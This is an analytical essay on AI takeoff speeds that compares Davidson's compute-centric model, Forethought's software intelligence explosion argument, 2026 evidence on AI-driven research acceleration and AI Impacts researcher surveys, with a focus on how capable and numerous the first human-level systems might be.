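*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could do 20% of intellectual work to AI that could do all of it. Davidson weighted each task by what people earned from it in 2020. He counted a task as one AI could do only if organisations could profitably hand it to AI within a year of making that a priority.

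His model tracks the "effective compute" in the largest training run:

effective compute = software × computing per dollar × dollars spent

Software works as a multiplier here. If better methods halve the compute needed to train a given system, every FLOP counts double.

Davidson guessed that full automation would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, but he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. He had little evidence to go on. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more increases of that size might be enough to go from 20% to full automation, which would be about a 90,000-fold increase. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggested an increase nearer 100-fold.

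He then estimated how fast developers would cover it:

| Method | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, no help from AI | 8 |
| Full model, no help from AI | 12 |
| Full model, AI helps with research and raises investment | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied assumptions | 3 |

In a tenth of the simulations the transition took less than ten months, and in another tenth it took more than twelve years.

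Davidson assumed that ability rises smoothly with effective compute, so his model can't produce a sudden leap. Any short transition in it comes from steep progress. He considered jumps separately and gave about a 6% chance to a jump around the human range worth more than ten years of earlier progress. AI Impacts uses ten years as its threshold for a discontinuity.

Some of his inputs now look too low. He assumed that software for training AGI would double in efficiency every two and a half years, and called this conservative. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of efficiency growth that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. At threefold a year, software alone would close a 10,000-fold gap in about eight years, the same time that all three factors together took in the simple calculation. The paper also cites an estimate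 that the supply of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. If the largest training runs grew that fast, they and the software gains would together close the gap in about four years without any help from AI.

### Ten trillion copies

Davidson's model implies that the hardware used to train AGI could run about ten trillion copies of it. His best guess was that training AGI with 2020 methods would take 10^36 FLOP, and that running one copy would take 10^16 FLOP per second. If training lasted 10^7 seconds, or about four months, the hardware would have to do the equivalent of 10^29 FLOP per second. That is enough to run 10^13 copies, which matches the figure in his summary.

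That is about 20 million times the 520,000 copies that a cluster could run after training a language model on 15 trillion tokens. A copy that wrote ten tokens a second at 10^16 FLOP per second would use 10^15 FLOP per token. By the usual rule that training on a token takes three times as much compute as writing one, 10^36 FLOP would be enough to train on about 330 billion billion tokens, far more text than exists.

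But training needn't consist of reading text. If a model has to work on a problem for weeks before anyone can tell whether it did well, each piece of feedback takes a huge amount of compute. Davidson gave some weight to this possibility, in which training a model takes vastly more compute than running it. If human-level AI instead comes from training much like today's, ten trillion is far too high.

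The *Takeoff speeds report*, the full account of the model, makes a more cautious claim about how many AGIs could run on the first day. In most simulations, it takes up to two years after the first AGI before the world's hardware can run 10 billion of them. By then AI is improving hardware and software very quickly, so part of that capacity comes from progress made after the first AGI arrived.

The report also assumes that AI will be cheap when it arrives. An A100 chip cost about $1 an hour to rent and did about 10^14 FLOP per second, so matching a common estimate of the brain's computation, 10^15 FLOP per second, would cost about $10 an hour. At Davidson's own guess of 10^16, it would cost about $100 an hour before any improvement in software. Davidson concedes in a footnote that AI may be very expensive to run when it first becomes able to do a valuable task.

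Davidson expected developers to use up some of this surplus on inference scaling before they had trained an AGI. In his example, the training run is a hundredth of the size needed for AGI, but the hardware could run 100 billion copies of an AGI if one existed. The developer uses that capacity to let the weaker model reason at length, and gets as much work done as a billion AGIs would do.

Including this possibility brought full automation forward by about five years in his best-guess case. It also lowered the starting point to a hundredth of the output that the same hardware would produce with a fully trained AGI. A billion workers would still be a very high start, but on a cluster with room for 520,000 copies, the same hundredfold reduction would leave only 5,200.

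### What the last tasks are worth

The effect of the copies, however many there are, depends on how much work still needs a person. In an example from Davidson, AI takes over half of all tasks, so people can concentrate on the other half and do twice as much of it. If AI also doubles the work done on its half, total output doubles. If AI does far more, output rises further, but the shortage of human work limits the gain. Under Davidson's guess about how strong that limit is, even unlimited AI would raise output only another fourfold, to eight times its original level.

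In general, if AI does a share *x* of the tasks, output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x) and at most 1/(1 − x)³:

| Share of tasks that AI does | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Going from 90% to 95% of tasks doubles the smallest gain and multiplies the largest by eight, although AI takes over only one more task in twenty. When AI can do every task, people no longer limit output. Like faster thinking, taking over the last human tasks could therefore raise output several times over without a large increase in ability.

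The largest gains in the table are too high for most purposes because the formula leaves out equipment. For example, a building firm with unlimited free architects would still need cranes. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AGIs with today's equipment would raise the world's output about sixfold and speed up research on computer hardware about a hundredfold. In software research, the relevant equipment is the compute for experiments.

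### A research staff of millions

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts from the point where AI can do all the work of researchers at the leading AI companies. This is a narrower standard than human-level AI, since an AI that meets it might still be bad at law or medicine.

Forethought estimated that the hardware needed to train a leading model in 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it at about ten words a second, and that within a few years the number would reach many millions. If each copy were as good as a top researcher, a company would have the equivalent of millions of top researchers. By comparison, perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worldwide did any kind of AI software research, and few of them worked on the most advanced systems.

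But the authors acknowledge that each copy may at first need thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one second. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts. They therefore claim only that falling running costs will lead AI to contribute orders of magnitude more research work than people "soon after" research can be automated.

If each copy needs 1,000 times as much compute as the larger estimate assumes, efficiency has to double about ten times to make up the difference. That takes five years if efficiency doubles every six months, as Forethought estimates it was doing, and ten months if it doubles every month. A low start would therefore last much longer if the first automated researchers didn't speed up research.

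The rest of the argument is about improvement after that point. Forethought uses a number, *r*, for how many times software doubles in efficiency each time the total research ever done on it doubles. With fixed hardware, twice the efficiency means twice as many AI researchers, so each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is 0.7, each takes 35% longer and progress gradually slows. If *r* is 3, each takes only 63% as long and progress keeps speeding up.

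Estimates of *r* from past research include 0.8 for computer chess and 1.4 for image recognition, though the image recognition figure could be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.4. After allowing for fixed hardware, Forethought estimates that *r* is roughly 0.5 to 2, which leaves open whether progress would speed up or slow down. Even if *r* were 0.7, software whose efficiency first doubled in a month would become about 30 times as efficient within a year.

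None of this raises the starting level. The number of copies on the first day depends on the available hardware and how much of it each copy needs, and *r* affects only what happens after that. Forethought says its analysis doesn't rely on sudden jumps in capability.

### More researchers, the same experiments

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes compute. Running more copies of an AI that does this research doesn't add chips, so the copies might spend most of their time waiting for compute.

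How much this matters depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. Suppose, as an invented example, that research depends equally on labour and experiments, and only the amount of labour grows:

| Research labour | If nothing can replace an experiment | If thinking replaces few experiments | If it replaces them fairly easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 1 | 3.8 | 32 |
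| 1 million times | 1 | 4.0 | 1,000 |

The middle column uses the same degree of shortage that Davidson assumed between human and automated tasks. A million times the labour could speed up research a thousandfold, fourfold or not at all. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to measure how well labour and experiments substitute for each other in AI research, but its results were inconclusive.

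The table may also overstate how much the new researchers would contribute, because it keeps the number of experiments fixed. If the company runs the copies on the chips it uses for research, it can do fewer experiments than before.

Forethought has several replies. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers could design better experiments, catch bugs before a run starts and stop a run once its result is clear. They could also work on things that take little compute, such as the tools and instructions given to a model.

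The first reply doesn't apply on the first day, because the researchers won't yet have made the software more efficient. The others could apply immediately. They would probably help a lot, but they seem very unlikely to make a million researchers a thousand times as useful as a thousand. Starting with many more AI researchers would thus increase the pace of AI research by a much smaller factor than the increase in their number. In work that needs no experiments, such as drafting contracts, the usefulness of extra copies would be limited mainly by demand for that work.

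If each new generation takes months to train, that also limits how quickly even perfect ideas can improve AI. Forethought answers that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, a 30-fold gain could let them train a model three times as fast with ten times the effective compute. Training time, too, affects how fast AI improves after the first human-level system arrives.

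### The evidence from 2026

By 2026 AI was doing enough research that people could look for the effects growth models predict. In July Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers". It also judged that Opus 5 fell short of the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI's contribution is large enough for progress to keep speeding up with no more people or chips. They multiply three quantities:

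- how much faster software improves when research effort grows;
- how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable;
- how much more capable AI becomes when software improves.

Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. If their product is above one, an improvement in software leads to a larger one in the next round, and progress accelerates by itself. If it is below one, the effect fades.

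They then express the condition in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents came out. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", although it seems to be growing.

At 15 points a year, a 9% gain per point makes research about 3.6 times as productive after a year, while a 15% gain per point would make it about eight times as productive. So AI can make research much more productive without setting off a self-sustaining acceleration.

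The estimate is rough, and newer evidence could change it. Anthropic's staff told METR in October that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. If that gain is spread over the 24 points between o1 and GPT-6 Astra, it comes to about 11% a point, still below the threshold. This calculation is uncertain because the internal model isn't on the public index.

Acceleration can also stop. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI improves only one of two processes that a developer needs. If each uses half of the compute, cutting one's use to zero only halves the total. A separate note, METR (2026), says shortages of data, compute and experiments could also slow acceleration. But two of the same researchers write in the note that the evidence for any of these isn't overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

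*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cautions against judging AI self-improvement by how fast progress looks. In its model, each improvement can start to cause a larger one before anyone notices faster progress, much as an epidemic can be growing while there are still few cases. Rapid progress can also have other causes, such as more spending. The shift to each improvement causing a larger one needn't happen at human level or any other particular level of ability.

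Anthropic's finding and the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues both concern AI that still needs people for much of the work. By Davidson's formula, the largest gains come when that need disappears, so both are weak evidence against a high start. They are better evidence about the systems just before human level, which users say already make research several times as productive. A larger contribution from those systems leaves less for the first human-level system to add.

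Early acceleration could raise the starting point of human-level AI in one way. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow ability, such as making algorithms more efficient, from the broad ability that most jobs need. Narrow ability might improve faster because a computer can check the results. AI could then make software very efficient before any system was good at everything, so the first human-level system would need little computing power and many copies could run from the start.

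### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts has surveyed machine-learning researchers about what would follow human-level AI. In 2016 it wrote to the 1,634 people who had published at either of two leading conferences the year before, and 352 responded. It repeated the survey in 2022 and received 738 responses.

The survey asked people to suppose that "high-level machine intelligence" existed, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It then asked how likely machines were to be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within two years and within thirty years of that point. According to the question, "vastly better" could mean vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. The survey also asked about a dramatic increase, for example tenfold, in the world's rate of technological progress.

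| Median answer | Within two years | Within thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| Machines vastly better than people, 2016 | 10% | 50% |
| Machines vastly better than people, 2022 | 10% | 60% |
| Technological progress dramatically faster, 2016 | 20% | 80% |

If machines were vastly better than people on the day they arrived, they would also be vastly better within two years. So to be consistent, any of these researchers who gave 10% for two years should give at most 10% for the first day, and probably less, since two years leave time for a lot of improvement.

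But the survey's definition requires machines to be cheaper than people at every task, so a human-level system that cost $1,000 an hour wouldn't count. The jump from nothing to such a system, or the later fall in its price, would come before the period the question covers. The survey also has no question about how many copies would run or how fast they would think. A million copies of a merely competent worker would be a high start, but they might not count as vastly better than people at any profession.

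In 2016, surveyed experts gave a dramatic speed-up in technological progress within two years of human-level AI twice the median chance they gave vastly better machines. Some may have expected large numbers of ordinary AI workers to speed up progress before any machine was far superior to people.

Davidson expected AI to go from human level to far beyond it in less than a year, unless people chose to slow it down. The median survey respondent thought a similar advance unlikely even in two years. Different definitions may explain part of the disagreement, since Davidson counted only intellectual tasks, while the survey covered all professions, including those that need robots. He also derived his answer from the amount of research AGIs could do, which respondents weren't asked to work out.

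Small changes in wording can greatly change survey answers. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date moved to 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Wording moved this forecast by 69 years, so a small difference between estimates, such as between a 10% and a 20% chance of a high start, means little.

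About 21% of the people AI Impacts wrote to answered its survey in 2016, and 17% did in 2022. Researchers who think a lot about advanced AI may have been more willing to take part, or those who find the subject silly less willing. The 2022 respondents also answered before ChatGPT came out, so they hadn't seen the systems that now do much of the routine work in their field.
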